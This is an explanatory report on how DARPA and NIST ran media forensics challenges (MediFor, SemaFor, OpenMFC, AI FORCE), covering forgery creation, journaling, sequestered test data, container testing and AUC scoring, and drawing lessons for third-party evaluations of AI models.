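# Lessons from government-run media forensics challenges for third-party AI evaluations

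## What were the forensics challenges, and what is a third-party AI evaluation?

Starting in 2016, US government agencies and their contractors ran the media forensics challenges to test software that detects faked images, video, audio and text. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid university and company teams to build the software. Other organisations then tested it on material the teams had not seen. The challenges produced a long public record of how one organisation can test AI that another has built. Governments and AI companies now need such tests to find out whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

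### Media forensics

*2018 MediFor Challenge* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2019) defines media forensics as the work of finding out whether a recording or picture is authentic and whether anyone has tampered with it. *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* (Guan, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) shows an altered photograph from the challenges beside the original. Someone copied an umbrella in the picture and pasted the copy back in (a clone), then pasted in a polar bear from another picture (a splice). The altered picture is the probe, the item a system must assess. A detector returns a score for how likely it is that someone altered the probe, and some detectors also return a map of the pixels that changed.

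*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) divides the clues into digital, physical and semantic. A polar bear pasted into a photograph might have compression traces that don't match its surroundings (digital), cast a shadow at the wrong angle (physical), or appear in a country that has no polar bears (semantic). People have faked photographs for about as long as photographs have existed, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a convincing fake now takes much less skill and money.

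### From MediFor to AI FORCE

DARPA's first programme in the field, Media Forensics (MediFor), ran from 2016 to 2020, with some work on data starting in 2015. According to the programme's official summary, *MediFor*, manipulators had the advantage because editing software was cheap and good, while forensic tools were fragile, hard to run at scale and able to check only some aspects of an image. DARPA wanted a single platform that would detect a manipulation, describe how it was done and judge the overall integrity of the image or video.

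To measure the teams' progress, DARPA turned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST's tests were first called the Nimble Challenge. For the programme's kickoff in 2016, as Guan and colleagues recount, NIST made a practice set of about 1,100 images, in which each fake contained just one edit (a clone, a splice or a removal). The first full evaluation followed in 2017. In 2018 NIST renamed the series the Media Forensics Challenge (MFC), and the next three yearly rounds were called MFC18, MFC19 and MFC20. The part of the test data that NIST released to the teams grew from about 4,000 images in 2017 to about 20,000 in 2020. By then the teams also had to analyse video, identify which camera had taken a picture, and reconstruct an image's history by searching a pool of two million other images. Most participants were MediFor teams,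 though NIST let in a small number of outsiders.

After MediFor ended, NIST continued the evaluations as OpenMFC, which released its first data in August 2020. Anyone in the world could enter for free, but NIST did not pay participants. OpenMFC largely reused old data. The main image test described in NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* was the MFC19 set of more than 16,000 images under a new name. The last scheduled round closed in October 2023, and NIST now lists the evaluation as finished. Guan and colleagues counted more than 300 people at 150 organisations using the MFC sets for research by 2021.

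DARPA started its next programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), in 2020. DARPA's *SemaFor* summary explains the reasoning. Forgers needed little extra effort to fool detectors that relied on statistical fingerprints, but the image generators of the time made mistakes of meaning, such as a face with mismatched earrings. A defender needs to find only one such mistake, so a forger has to get every detail right. SemaFor added text and audio to images and video, and it also covered whether each item really came from its supposed source and whether someone had faked it with malicious intent. The programme manager's briefing for would-be bidders, *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), set out three phases of 18, 18 and 12 months, with an evaluation every eight months.

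Researchers outside the programme could not enter those evaluations, so they had no way to measure their work against the programme's. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for starting an open contest. DARPA had already announced a series of public mini-challenges, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE), starting in the week of 18 March 2024 (*Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition*, 2024). In one, participants had to tell wholly AI-generated images from authentic ones, including authentic images retouched by ordinary means. In another, they had to identify which publicly available model had generated an image.

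SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) reports that the following March the agency signed a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), a product-testing body within UL Research Institutes. DSRI took over AI FORCE and became responsible for announcing its results and awarding research grants. It also sponsored the SAFE audio challenge in 2025, and its director helped organise a companion video challenge, described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026). Each challenge drew about a dozen teams and more than 600 submissions. Both had strong ties to SemaFor because some of their organisers came from two of its contractors, Aptima and Systems & Technology Research.

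### Who did what

In MediFor, the roles were clearly divided. DARPA funded the programme, and the research teams under contract to it, which DARPA calls performers, built detectors. From 2017 onwards, the defence contractor PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver collected images and video and made the fakes. According to Fiscus and colleagues, NIST defined the tasks, assembled the test sets, devised the metrics, wrote the scoring software and compiled the final report.

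Guan and colleagues call the separation of detector builders from data makers one of the key ideas in the design. The teams building detectors, known as performers, could advise on the data but could not supply any. The concern was that a team that helped make the test data would produce fakes simpler than those found in the real world, tune its software to one favourite kind of edit, or know in advance what the test contained.

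NIST and the data makers were independent of the performers, but not of the programme. PAR worked under a DARPA-sponsored contract, and NIST under an interagency agreement. A sponsor deciding which teams to back has good reason to want accurate scores for each of them, but less reason to want to hear that the whole programme is failing. Nothing in the published documents suggests that DARPA pressured NIST, but the arrangement did not protect the results from the sponsor's interests as it did from the performers'.

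SemaFor's rules for bidders separated evaluation from development. Turek's briefing divides the work among four groups: those who build detectors, one team that combines their outputs into a working system, one that evaluates, and several that study what forgers might do next and set challenges accordingly. The team that won the evaluation contract could not also build detectors or the combined system, because of what the briefing calls an "inherent conflict of interest". Challenge setters could hold other roles if they had a plan for managing the conflict.

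DARPA (2021) announced the winners in March 2021. Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the detector teams, and Lockheed Martin led the work on the combined system. The challenge setters included NVIDIA, whose researchers build image generators. PAR got both data curation and evaluation, whereas under MediFor it had helped make the data and NIST had done the scoring.

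Who led SemaFor's evaluation after that is less clear, because PAR and Aptima, a Massachusetts research company, both have a claim. According to HigherGov's *HR001120C0126*, a listing of the federal contract, DARPA hired PAR in June 2020 for up to $11.9 million, later cut the sum to $11.2 million, and moved the end date from June to December 2024. But Aptima (2023) listed SemaFor among its test and evaluation projects while PAR's contract was still running, and Aptima (2025) called itself the programme's "test and evaluation lead". Most likely, PAR led at the start and Aptima had taken over by the end, with PAR still under contract. Neither DARPA nor the two companies dated the handover in these announcements, so the date of a SemaFor result from the middle years isn't enough to establish which company led the evaluation.

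### Held-out data and overfitting

Keeping builders away from the test lets evaluators judge a system on held-out data, meaning data that nobody used to build or tune it.

Suppose a team trains a detector on 1,000 photographs, half of them fake. One artist made all 500 fakes and saved them at a lower quality setting than the genuine photographs. The detector can classify nearly all the photographs correctly by learning to recognise the quality setting, without learning anything about forgery. It will then do no better than chance on 200 new photographs, half of them fake, that were all saved at the same setting. This is called overfitting, which means doing well on known data in a way that does not carry over to new data.

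Holding data back is necessary for a fair test, but it doesn't guarantee one. The new photographs exposed the fault only because they differed from the old ones in the right respect. Another 200 from the same artist, saved in her usual way, would also have been held-out data, and the detector would have passed easily.

Held-out data also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody ever sees the answers. Suppose a team submits twenty versions of a program that guesses on a test of 100 photographs. Each version has an even chance of being right on each photograph, so the scores will average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. But the best of the twenty will on average get about 59, by luck. If the team learns its scores and keeps the best version, it appears to have gained nine points, though the program is still only guessing. On 100 new photographs, that version would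 score around 50.

Teams try many versions of their software and keep what scores well, and a whole research field can do this together on a shared test set. Trapeznikov and colleagues name this as a weakness of existing public benchmarks. In their video challenge, they allowed three submissions a day and reported scores on only part of the data while the contest ran. The final ranking used the full set, including video sources on which teams had received no feedback. In MediFor, NIST kept a second group of data sets sequestered from 2017 on, meaning the data never left the evaluator's control and performers had to hand over their software to be scored on it.

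### Third-party evaluation of AI models

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI system. MediFor's tests fit this definition because NIST built none of the detectors it scored. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help someone do it, for example in biology or cyberattacks. Some evaluations are both, but AI companies run many dangerous-capability evaluations on their own models, and an outside tester may examine a harmless capability, such as a detector's ability to spot an out-of-place polar bear.

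Two government bodies are among the main outside evaluators of advanced models: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The independent research organisations METR and Apollo Research do similar work. Developers also bring in specialist firms.

Amazon's technical report on its Nova models (Amazon, 2025) gives an example of the last kind. A Deloitte team that was formerly the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific asked a model 30 questions to test for scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use biological weapons. The team probed further where the first answers looked worrying. Amazon says it chose its outside testers for their standing in the industry, their work with other AI developers and their part in shaping standards. These criteria are sensible, but Amazon applied them to choose its own testers,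 whereas MediFor performers had no say in whether NIST evaluated them.

The builder has a stake in the result in both settings. A performer wanted its detector to look capable, while an AI developer about to release a model would usually prefer it to look incapable, at least of helping with weapons. Someone who neither built the system nor ran the test has to decide whether to believe the result. How must evaluators handle data, secrecy, scoring and money to earn that belief, and how much of what DARPA and NIST did would work on an AI model? The people who ran the forensics challenges were writing about fakes, not dangerous AI, so most of the answer has to be inferred from what they did and how it turned out.

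## How was the test data made, and who made it?

To score a detector, an evaluator needs reference data that give the correct answer for each probe and record how someone made it. The answer includes whether the image is fake and, for some tasks, which pixels changed and in what order. In most computer vision research, collecting such answers is tedious but easy, because a person can look at a photograph and write down that it contains a dog. But Robertson, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulation Data Collection and Annotation Tool for Media Forensics*, point out that a person looking at a finished image may not know whether anyone has altered it, let alone where. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, call it "nearly impossible" to work out the changes afterwards.

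Comparing a manipulated photograph with the original can fail to show the full altered region. Robertson and colleagues demonstrated this with a picture of a yellow ball. A manipulator cut a polygon containing the ball out of one photograph and pasted it into another, taken under very similar conditions. The altered region was the whole polygon, but subtracting the original from the finished picture picked out only half a ball, presumably because the other pasted pixels closely matched the ones they replaced. Algorithms in a commercial forensics package responded to the polygon or its border, so an evaluator who used the subtraction as the answer key would have marked them wrong. This was a single demonstration, built to make the point, but the same error can occur whenever pasted material resembles what it covers.

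The data team had to record the edits itself as the artist made them, because it could not rely on the histories that editing programs such as Photoshop keep. According to Robertson and colleagues, these histories leave out details that evaluators need, do not separate out steps that the artist later undid, and name operations differently from program to program.

### From camera to test image

The team started with photographs whose full history it knew. Team members took the photographs themselves and recorded the camera and its settings. A photograph downloaded from the internet might already have been edited, and a detector that flagged the edit would be scored as raising a false alarm. The team also used each camera to take evenly lit, featureless pictures and pictures with the lens cap on. These capture the faint noise pattern of the camera's sensor, which works as a fingerprint for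 checking whether that camera took a particular picture. By 2019 the team had registered 574 cameras in this way.

Professional manipulators then altered the photographs. Guan and colleagues describe them as experts and artists who worked in Photoshop, GIMP and other programs. Their fakes had to imitate real forgeries and cover all the common kinds of edit. A realistic forgery usually takes several edits. *The 2017 Nimble Challenge Evaluation* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an invented insurance claim in which a driver blames an excavating firm for his crash into its ditch. To produce the evidence, a manipulator pasted a car into a photograph of the site, added the car's shadow, then copied the arm of a digger and hid a fence.

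As they worked, the manipulators logged every step in the journaling tool, a program PAR wrote. They entered the type of operation, the software and its version, the settings and, where it mattered, the purpose, since the same paste command can add an object or cover one up. The tool saved the picture after each step, compared it with the previous version and produced a mask, a map of the changed pixels. It also checked for mistakes. For example, a careless crop can also resize the picture slightly, so a test of crop detectors would partly test resize detectors.

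The finished record, or journal, is a graph in which each saved picture is a node and each operation links the picture before it to the picture after it. The links only run forwards, so no picture can be its own ancestor. The untouched photograph at the start is the base, and any picture that supplies material for pasting is a donor. The team knew exactly where every base came from, but donors could come from anywhere.

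The base of the polar bear picture is a beach photograph with an umbrella in it. The manipulator pasted in an enlarged copy of the umbrella, adjusted the picture's tones and, some steps later, pasted in a polar bear from a donor photograph. In the reference files that Guan and colleagues describe, each of these operations has a row with the pictures before and after it, the type of operation and a colour for its mask. A second file lists, in order, the operations between the probe and its base. Joining the two files gives the probe's full history.

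The 2017 mask format held a single layer, so when two edits overlapped, one mask covered part of the other. In one image, the bear's orange mask covered part of the umbrella's teal one. From 2018, NIST stored each operation's mask in a separate layer of the file, which preserved both masks in full. Masks also had to stay lined up with the final picture. If a manipulator pasted an object and then cropped or rotated the whole image, the tool applied the same crop or rotation to the object's mask. Seam carving, which shrinks a picture by removing thin, winding paths of pixels, was harder to track, so Robertson and colleagues gave the tool its own version that logged every path it removed.

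NIST could then check which edits a detector had found. It compared one system's map of suspicious pixels with the masks, using a correlation measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The system scored 0.541 against all the edits together, 0.713 against the copied umbrella alone and 0 against the polar bear alone, so it had found the umbrella and missed the bear.

### More test images from each forgery

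Robertson and colleagues report that in an early trial, annotating a forgery took nearly as long as making it. They therefore looked for ways to get more probes from each journal. One was to use the intermediate images saved in it, since these were forgeries too. A long journal could hold more than 50 of them.

An extension tool could also add new branches to a human's journal. It started from a saved picture and applied scripted operations, such as saving the picture at six levels of compression or imitating what Facebook does to an upload. Saving ten pictures at six compression levels, for example, would produce 60 more test images with no more work from the artist. Another tool created forgeries without an artist by applying random sequences of operations, and it produced a complete journal for each.

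By 2019 the collection had reached the following size:

| Material | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Known-origin originals | about 176,000 | about 11,000 |
| Manipulated items | about 100,000 | about 4,000 |
| Journals | about 5,000 | over 500 |
| Downloads from the internet | about 35 million | about 300,000 clips |

The downloads served mainly as a haystack, for tests in which a system had to find the pictures related to a probe.

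The number of manipulated images makes the collection look more varied than it was. Each journal yielded about 20 manipulated images on average, and images from the same journal have much in common. If a detector misses the polar bear at one compression level, it will probably miss it at the next, so 60 versions of one forgery are much weaker evidence than 60 separate forgeries. The ratio also varied a lot between data sets. According to Guan and colleagues, a 2018 development set had 38,000 probes and 432 journals, or 88 probes per journal, counting the genuine ones. The released 2020 test set had about eight per journal. The 2020 files also had a field for marking duplicates, so that a scorer could keep only one version of a picture.

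### What the records made possible

Because NIST had the journals, it could score the detectors on chosen subsets of the data and look for the conditions under which they failed. If it had only had a list of real and fake images, it could still have ranked the detectors, but it could not have chosen those subsets.

*MediFor Nimble Challenge Evaluation 2017* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the AUC of six teams' main systems varied with each of 17 recorded factors. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random manipulated image above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The analysis left out eight more factors that overlapped heavily with others or had too few examples. The number of edits mattered most, with an effect of 0.089, followed by the type of edit at 0.077. Whether the picture showed people hardly mattered, at 0.007. Overall, the systems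 did best on content-aware fill, in which software invents background to cover a hole, and worst on a smoothing filter.

These results are reported to three decimal places, but they are rough. Fiscus and colleagues had not yet calculated whether any of the effects were statistically significant, and they warned that the factors did not vary independently. For instance, the third-largest effect came from the complexity of the assignment given to the manipulator. Complex assignments often call for more edits, so the data could not cleanly separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the number of edits. The order of difficulty also differed from system to system, which is useful for a team trying to fix its own detector but rules out any simple list of hard forgeries.

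In the same analysis, whether a person or a program had done the editing made little difference on average across the six systems (an effect of 0.014). But four systems did better on the human forgeries, and the other two did better on the automatic ones. A test with only automatic forgeries would therefore have favoured some teams over others.

Fiscus and colleagues showed in 2020 that varying every factor independently would require too many images. Suppose a test covers 70 operations, each at two settings, with 125 examples of each combination. If every forgery contains one operation, the test needs 17,500 images, which was feasible. But the average MFC19 journal was about four operations deep. With four operations in a row, there are 70 × 70 × 70 × 70 possible sequences, and the test needs six billion images.

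NIST responded by running small studies that changed one thing at a time. One study compared three versions of blurred images. The first was only blurred, the second also had a camera's noise pattern put back in, and the third imitated the camera model as well. Their average ranks were 1.44, 2.02 and 2.54, with 1 as the easiest to detect, so each added disguise made detection harder. This result is much clearer than the 2017 rankings, but it covers only a tiny part of what a forger might do.

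In the compression study from the same series, NIST saved images at different quality levels, and the systems did best on the most heavily compressed ones. This is puzzling because compression destroys fine detail that could reveal a forgery. Perhaps the detectors had learned to treat the marks of resaving as a sign of tampering. That would help them in this test but cause false alarms on ordinary photographs that people had sent to each other.

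### Who could make test data

MediFor barred performers from supplying or designing test data, though they could give advice. According to Guan and colleagues, the aim was for performers to focus on real-world use and deliver a working prototype.

The rule protected the individual test items better than the method of making them. PAR published the journaling tool as open-source software, with a detailed user guide. NIST also released development data and part of its earlier test sets with the answers, while keeping other sets secret. A performer could study how the data team worked and produce any number of similar forgeries for training. Guan and colleagues suggest using both the data and the tool for this. There was good reason for this openness, since performers can hardly build a detector without examples. But by the fourth year, a performer that had trained on the data team's forgeries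 for three years was being tested on forgeries by people whose work it already knew.

The journaling tool included detection software, so manipulators could check how easily a machine would catch their work. This screens out weak forgeries, but it could also bias the test towards forgeries that beat those particular detectors, which would disadvantage any performer whose system works on similar principles.

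SemaFor had stricter rules on who could hold which contract. Turek kept the evaluation contractor out of building work and also barred any institution from winning awards for both the detectors and the combined system. But DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) allowed a company to lead a detector team and work as a subcontractor on the combined system, or the reverse, if the government got enough value from it. This exception applied only to those two jobs.

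MediFor had kept performers out of test design, but SemaFor let its detector teams advise on it. Turek listed their duties as including suggesting data sets and test scenarios and helping to design the evaluations. A practical reason for the change was that SemaFor tested whether an article really came from its supposed author, which a system can't judge without samples of that author's work. The evaluator was therefore told, in the answers to bidders, to coordinate with the other teams on which organisations and authors would appear in the test. Such coordination gives builders some advance knowledge of the test, even if they never see a probe.

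Detector teams also had to find their own training data, which DARPA encouraged them to draw from open sources. This should have made them less dependent on the evaluator's style of forgery, but it also meant that a good score might reflect good data collection as much as a good algorithm. In practice, the teams' training data may have been less separate from the evaluator's data, because the evaluator was to hand out sample development data. When DARPA announced PAR's selection in 2021, it also listed "ample and relevant training data" for the tools as part of the purpose.

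SemaFor also gave up a safeguard by putting data and evaluation under one contract. In MediFor, NIST checked the quality of the data team's forgeries before using them in a test. A company that both makes the data and scores the systems has to catch its own mistakes.

PAR's final SemaFor contract total was $11.2 million, or about $2.5 million a year, which gives a rough indication of what such work costs. HigherGov estimates that the contract supported 14 full-time staff on average. It paid for running the evaluations as well as making the data, and SemaFor needed text and audio too, so the total does not show what MediFor's images cost. The contract was cost plus fixed fee, which means the government repays the contractor's expenses and adds a set amount, so PAR's fee did not depend on how well the detectors did.

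### One team's habits

One team made the data with one tool, so a "clone" was recorded in much the same way in 2017 as in 2020. NIST needed that consistency to compare results by type of edit. However, the team's habits could also show up in every forgery.

The standard workflow for making forgeries could itself give them away. Robertson and colleagues describe how manipulators converted a photograph to PNG, a format that loses no detail, then edited it and converted it back. They often finished by reapplying the camera's own compression settings and altering the file's descriptive data, to stop detectors from relying on trivial clues. But the genuine photographs came straight from the camera, so a detector could separate them from the forgeries by recognising traces of this routine, just as it could by recognising the quality setting in the example of the 1,000 photographs. Those traces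 may be faint, but forensic software looks for faint traces. *IMD2020* (2020), which describes a later set of manipulated images, explains that each camera, compression level and type of editing leaves its own.

Evaluators can control for some of the forgers' habits by putting genuine photographs through the same routine and leaving out only the forgery. NIST did some of this to study compression, saving both unaltered originals and manipulated images at various settings. This method deals with habits the evaluator has thought of, but not with an artist's preference for a certain brush or tendency to paste objects near the middle of the picture.

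DARPA had seen the problem by 2019. Turek asked prospective evaluators to explain how they would find and separate hidden factors "unintentionally correlated across evaluation probes". SemaFor also had several groups of challenge setters, who were to help the evaluator gather more forgeries made with the latest methods. This kept the test from depending on one team's preferences and made any one forger's habits less useful to a detector. Finding out whether detectors had learned the habits of MediFor's forgers still required testing the detectors on forgeries by people who had never used the journaling tool.

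## How was the test data kept secret?

Even a well-made forgery is a poor test of a detector whose builders have already studied it, so from 2017 NIST split each year's test data into three parts. It gave Evaluation Part 1 to the teams and planned to publish it eventually. It withheld Parts 2 and 3 and never intended to give them to the teams.

### Three parts

In 2017, Part 1 held 4,077 of roughly 10,000 images and 360 of 1,083 videos, according to Fiscus and colleagues. NIST planned to have 50,000 images and 5,000 videos in the next round, according to its sign-up page, *Media Forensics Challenge 2018*. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports 17,421 images in that year's Part 1, 3,265 of them manipulated, and 1,036 videos. NIST also listed a 2018 set of about 80,000 images and 2,868 videos as not for release. That count may include Part 1, but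 even then NIST held back more than three times as many images as it released.

Lee and colleagues treat Parts 2 and 3 alike, so we can only guess why there are two. Perhaps NIST wanted a spare, since even held-out data becomes less reliable with repeated use.

The sequestered parts were probably less secret in 2017 than the name suggests. Guan and colleagues say they began that year, but Fiscus and colleagues offered all 10,000 of the 2017 test images to participants in the 2018 round, with answers for only a third of them, and NIST did not try out containers until 2018. Most likely, the teams in 2017 ran their software on the whole set on their own computers, and only the answers to the other two thirds stayed secret. A team without the answers can't check its work, but it can still look at the images and tune its software to them. NIST's sign-up page for the next round, *Media Forensics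 Challenge 2019*, similarly lists 50,000 test images from 2018, but NIST had planned that number before the 2018 test, so it is weak evidence of what teams received.

NIST split each set it handed out into two packages. The probe package had the images and an index listing them. The reference package had the answers, which NIST withheld until the test was over. In Guan and colleagues' template for these sets, each image's file name is a meaningless string of characters, so no one can tell from the name whether the image is fake.

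Carelessness can undo such precautions. Fiscus and colleagues' slides on the 2017 results, now on NIST's public website, include the user name and password for the page with the full results. That login protected scores rather than test images, and NIST may have changed it before posting the slides.

### Take-home and container tests

*Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) describes two ways of running a test. In a take-home evaluation, NIST sent the probes to the teams, who ran their own software and sent back the outputs. In a container evaluation, each team submitted its software in a container, a package that includes a program and everything it needs to run on another machine. The evaluators then ran the software on data withheld from the teams.

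In a take-home test, the team has both the images and the software, so NIST could not see how a team arrived at its answers. A team could have people judge the images by eye. At 30 seconds per image, the 2018 Part 1 would take one person about 145 hours, so four people could finish in a working week. They would miss many good forgeries but might catch some that the software missed. A team could also keep adjusting its detector until the outputs on the test images looked plausible. Nothing in NIST's results suggests that a team did either, but a take-home test would be unlikely to reveal it.

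With containers, the team has to trust the evaluator. The evaluator holds a working copy of the detector, which it could study or pass to a rival, and the team can't check that the detector ran properly. A team could still hide code in the container to send the test images back to itself, but the evaluator can block this by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

In a take-home test, each team pays for its own computing, but when teams submit containers, the evaluator pays for all of it. Fiscus and colleagues counted 82 image detection systems in 2020, each with 20,000 images to judge. If every system took ten seconds per image, running them all would keep a single machine busy for 190 days. Containers also add a risk for teams, because software that worked on their own machines may crash on the evaluator's, on an image they aren't allowed to see. NIST counted such a failure as a low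 probability of manipulation.

In MediFor, a company called Data Machines ran the containers and passed the outputs to NIST for scoring. Data Machines completed a trial in 2018. In 2019, it used containers for detecting manipulated images and videos, including finding where in an image or when in a video the edits occurred. In 2020, it added camera verification, the image-history tasks and finding edited regions within video frames. The change was also meant to help separate MediFor teams that combined the outputs of many detectors. Fiscus and colleagues note that these teams needed access to the detectors themselves to train their systems.

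It is less clear who ran submitted software in SemaFor, but it was probably PAR or Aptima, whichever was leading the evaluation at the time.

Evaluators can also run containers on released data, so using containers does not by itself keep a test secret. Fiscus and colleagues, for example, reported container results for Part 1 of the 2020 test, which teams had received. Even then, a container helps because it fixes the software at a known date. The best container entry for locating edits in those images had an identifier stamped 8 March 2019, about a year before NIST issued the images. If that is when the team packaged its software, the team can't have tuned it to that test.

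Outsiders have seen less of the secret tests than of the open ones. Lee and colleagues' summary of the 2018 results covers only the take-home test, so it doesn't show how the systems did on data that no team had seen.

NIST's ActEV Prize Challenge, a contest for software that recognises activities in long video recordings, began with an open leaderboard and then moved to sequestered testing. This order lets teams enter with little effort at first, and the secret test can then reveal any leaders who did well only on the leaderboard. MediFor instead used take-home and container tests within the same yearly round.

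### The 2018 calendar

NIST published this schedule for the 2018 test. It called the dates tentative, so some of them may have moved.

| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 March | NIST sends out the background images |
| 28 March | NIST unlocks the background images |
| 4 April | NIST sends out the encrypted probes |
| 11 April | NIST releases the keys to the image probes |
| 18 April | NIST releases the keys to the video probes |
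| 2 May | Teams submit their main results |
| 4 May | NIST releases small collections of related images |
| 9 May | Teams submit results for those collections |
| 16 May | NIST releases the scores |

Teams received the background images first because these were the images they had to search through in the search tasks. Lee and colleagues put the final number at just over a million. Teams had two weeks to index the collection before they could open the first probe.

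NIST probably encrypted the probes because the files were so large. The 2018 Part 1 data was about 3.2 terabytes, which takes around three days to download at 100 megabits per second. NIST could send the encrypted files ahead and release the keys to everyone at once, so that teams with slow connections could start at the same time as the others. But the encryption controlled only when teams could open the files. They then had three weeks with the images and two with the videos.

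NIST released the small collections last for a different reason. One task was to search the million background images for those related to a probe and then reconstruct the probe's history. In an easier version, NIST supplied 200 images that included the related ones, so that it could test the reconstruction separately from the search. A team that received these 200 images too early could have skipped most of the search, so NIST waited until two days after the main deadline to release them.

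NIST's planned schedule for 2019 was looser. It listed no decryption keys for the probes and gave teams about eight weeks with the images and five with the videos. NIST also planned to release one set of related images on the same day as the image probes, this time without mixing in unrelated images. If NIST kept to that plan, teams had the answers to the search task for about eight weeks before their results were due, and only the rules prevented them from using those answers.

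### Rules that relied on trust

NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018) required teams to finish all training, model selection and tuning before running their software on the test data.

Systems also had to process every probe independently, so that nothing learned from one could affect the result for another. This mattered because several probes could come from the same journal. Suppose a test included both the beach photograph with the copied umbrella and the later version with the polar bear. A program could easily find the bear by comparing the two, but an investigator with a single suspicious photograph has no second copy to compare. The rule applied across tasks as well as within them, so it also covered the related images that NIST planned to release early. Teams could index the background images in advance, as long as the index did not change once they started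 processing the probes.

The third rule concerned old data. In 2017, Fiscus and colleagues told teams not to use that year's test data for training or development, but allowed them to use the one-third of the data with released answers as an internal test set. By 2019, NIST let teams train on earlier development and test data "at their own risk", but warned that it had not designed the data for that purpose.

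The 2018 data shows the risk. By Lee and colleagues' count, 96% of the images in the larger development set were manipulated, compared with 19% in Part 1. A team that trained on the development set had plenty of forgeries but only 1,429 genuine photographs, so it had little chance to learn how much genuine photographs vary.

Teams seem to have taken the risk anyway. The image detector that scored highest on the full 2020 Part 1 came from the company Mayachitra. Its name, as reported by Fiscus and colleagues, includes "mfc171819", which suggests that the company trained it on challenge data from 2017 to 2019. The name also includes "apr2020", a month after the test set's date of March 2020. April may only be when the company ran the detector, but NIST could not have told from the submitted outputs whether training had finished before the test began.

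In a take-home test, NIST could enforce deadlines and file formats, decide when teams could open the images, and keep the answers to itself. It had to trust teams on when they trained their systems, whether they treated each probe separately, and what their systems read. For example, in the "image only" condition, a system was allowed to use the pixels but not the file's header, which can record the camera and its settings, but the file a team downloaded might still contain the header.

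Evaluators can enforce much more with containers. They can require teams to submit their software before the test, start a fresh copy for each image so that nothing carries over, and strip the headers. It isn't clear whether Data Machines took all of these steps. Evaluators still can't tell from a container what data a team trained on before submitting it, so they would have to trust teams to follow any ban on training with old test data.

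### Held-back cameras, old tests and a retest

A new test image can still be too easy if it comes from a familiar camera. A team that has learned the camera's noise pattern can look for areas where the pattern is missing, which may mean that someone has pasted something in. This method is legitimate, but good results on known cameras are a poor predictor of how well a detector will work on images from unfamiliar ones.

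NIST therefore divided the cameras as well as the images. For one group of cameras, it gave teams the pictures they needed to learn the noise patterns, along with development images and the previous year's test images. It tracked how many images it had released from each camera so that teams had enough to train on. It held back another group of cameras, with all their pictures, for sequestered tests or gradual release later. An evaluator could do the same with forgers, keeping all of one forger's work for the secret test to see whether detectors trained on other forgers' work still caught it.

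Teams that signed up for the 2018 or 2019 round could get the development data straight away, but NIST released the previous test sets to them only after a dry run to check that its software could read their output. Performance in the dry run didn't matter, and NIST said that even random answers would do.

Guan and colleagues report that by July 2021 the public could get the 2016 and 2017 sets and at least some of the 2018 data. OpenMFC entrants were to get the 2019 images and videos without the answers. These were new to outsiders, but MediFor teams had been able to study them for two years. The sequestered sets from 2017 to 2020 were still in use for evaluations, according to Guan and colleagues. An entry in the US government's data catalogue, *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) Evaluation Datasets*, updated in 2025, lists evaluation data for all four years. It does not list which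 parts are included, so it is unclear from the entry whether Parts 2 and 3 are still secret.

Old test data also gave NIST a way to measure progress. The schedule for the 2018 round set aside 1 to 8 December 2017 for retesting the teams' systems, with a report to the teams and DARPA a week later. Using the same images ensures that a new version of a detector doesn't score better because the test got easier, which can happen when the images change from year to year.

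The schedule does not name the data for the retest. It was most likely the 2017 test set, because NIST scored systems again on both Part 1 and the rest of that set after publishing the Part 1 answers. Teams had received those answers by the summer, so a better score on Part 1 might mean only that they had tuned their software to it. The rest of the set, whose answers were still unreleased, allowed a fairer comparison, though an imperfect one if teams already had those images, as seems likely.

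## How were systems scored?

To compare a retested detector with its earlier version or with a rival, NIST had to reduce thousands of answers to a few numbers. A detector gave each probe a score between 0 and 1. NIST let each team choose its own scale within that range, as long as the team used the same scale throughout the test, so one team's 0.6 could mean something different from another's. NIST's main detection measures therefore depended only on how a system ranked the images.

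### Ranking fakes above genuine images

To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every image that scores above it. Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives five genuine photographs 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, it catches two of the four fakes and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches three fakes but also flags one genuine photograph.

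Write TP for the fakes it flags, FN for the fakes it misses, FP for the genuine images it flags and TN for the genuine images it passes. Then:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. One can get the same number without drawing anything, by pairing every fake with every genuine image and counting how often the fake has the higher score:

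AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + half the ties) / (number of fakes × number of genuine images)

The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The fakes at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five genuine photographs, the fake at 0.6 outscores four, and the fake at 0.3 outscores two. That makes 16 pairs out of 20, so the AUC is 0.80.

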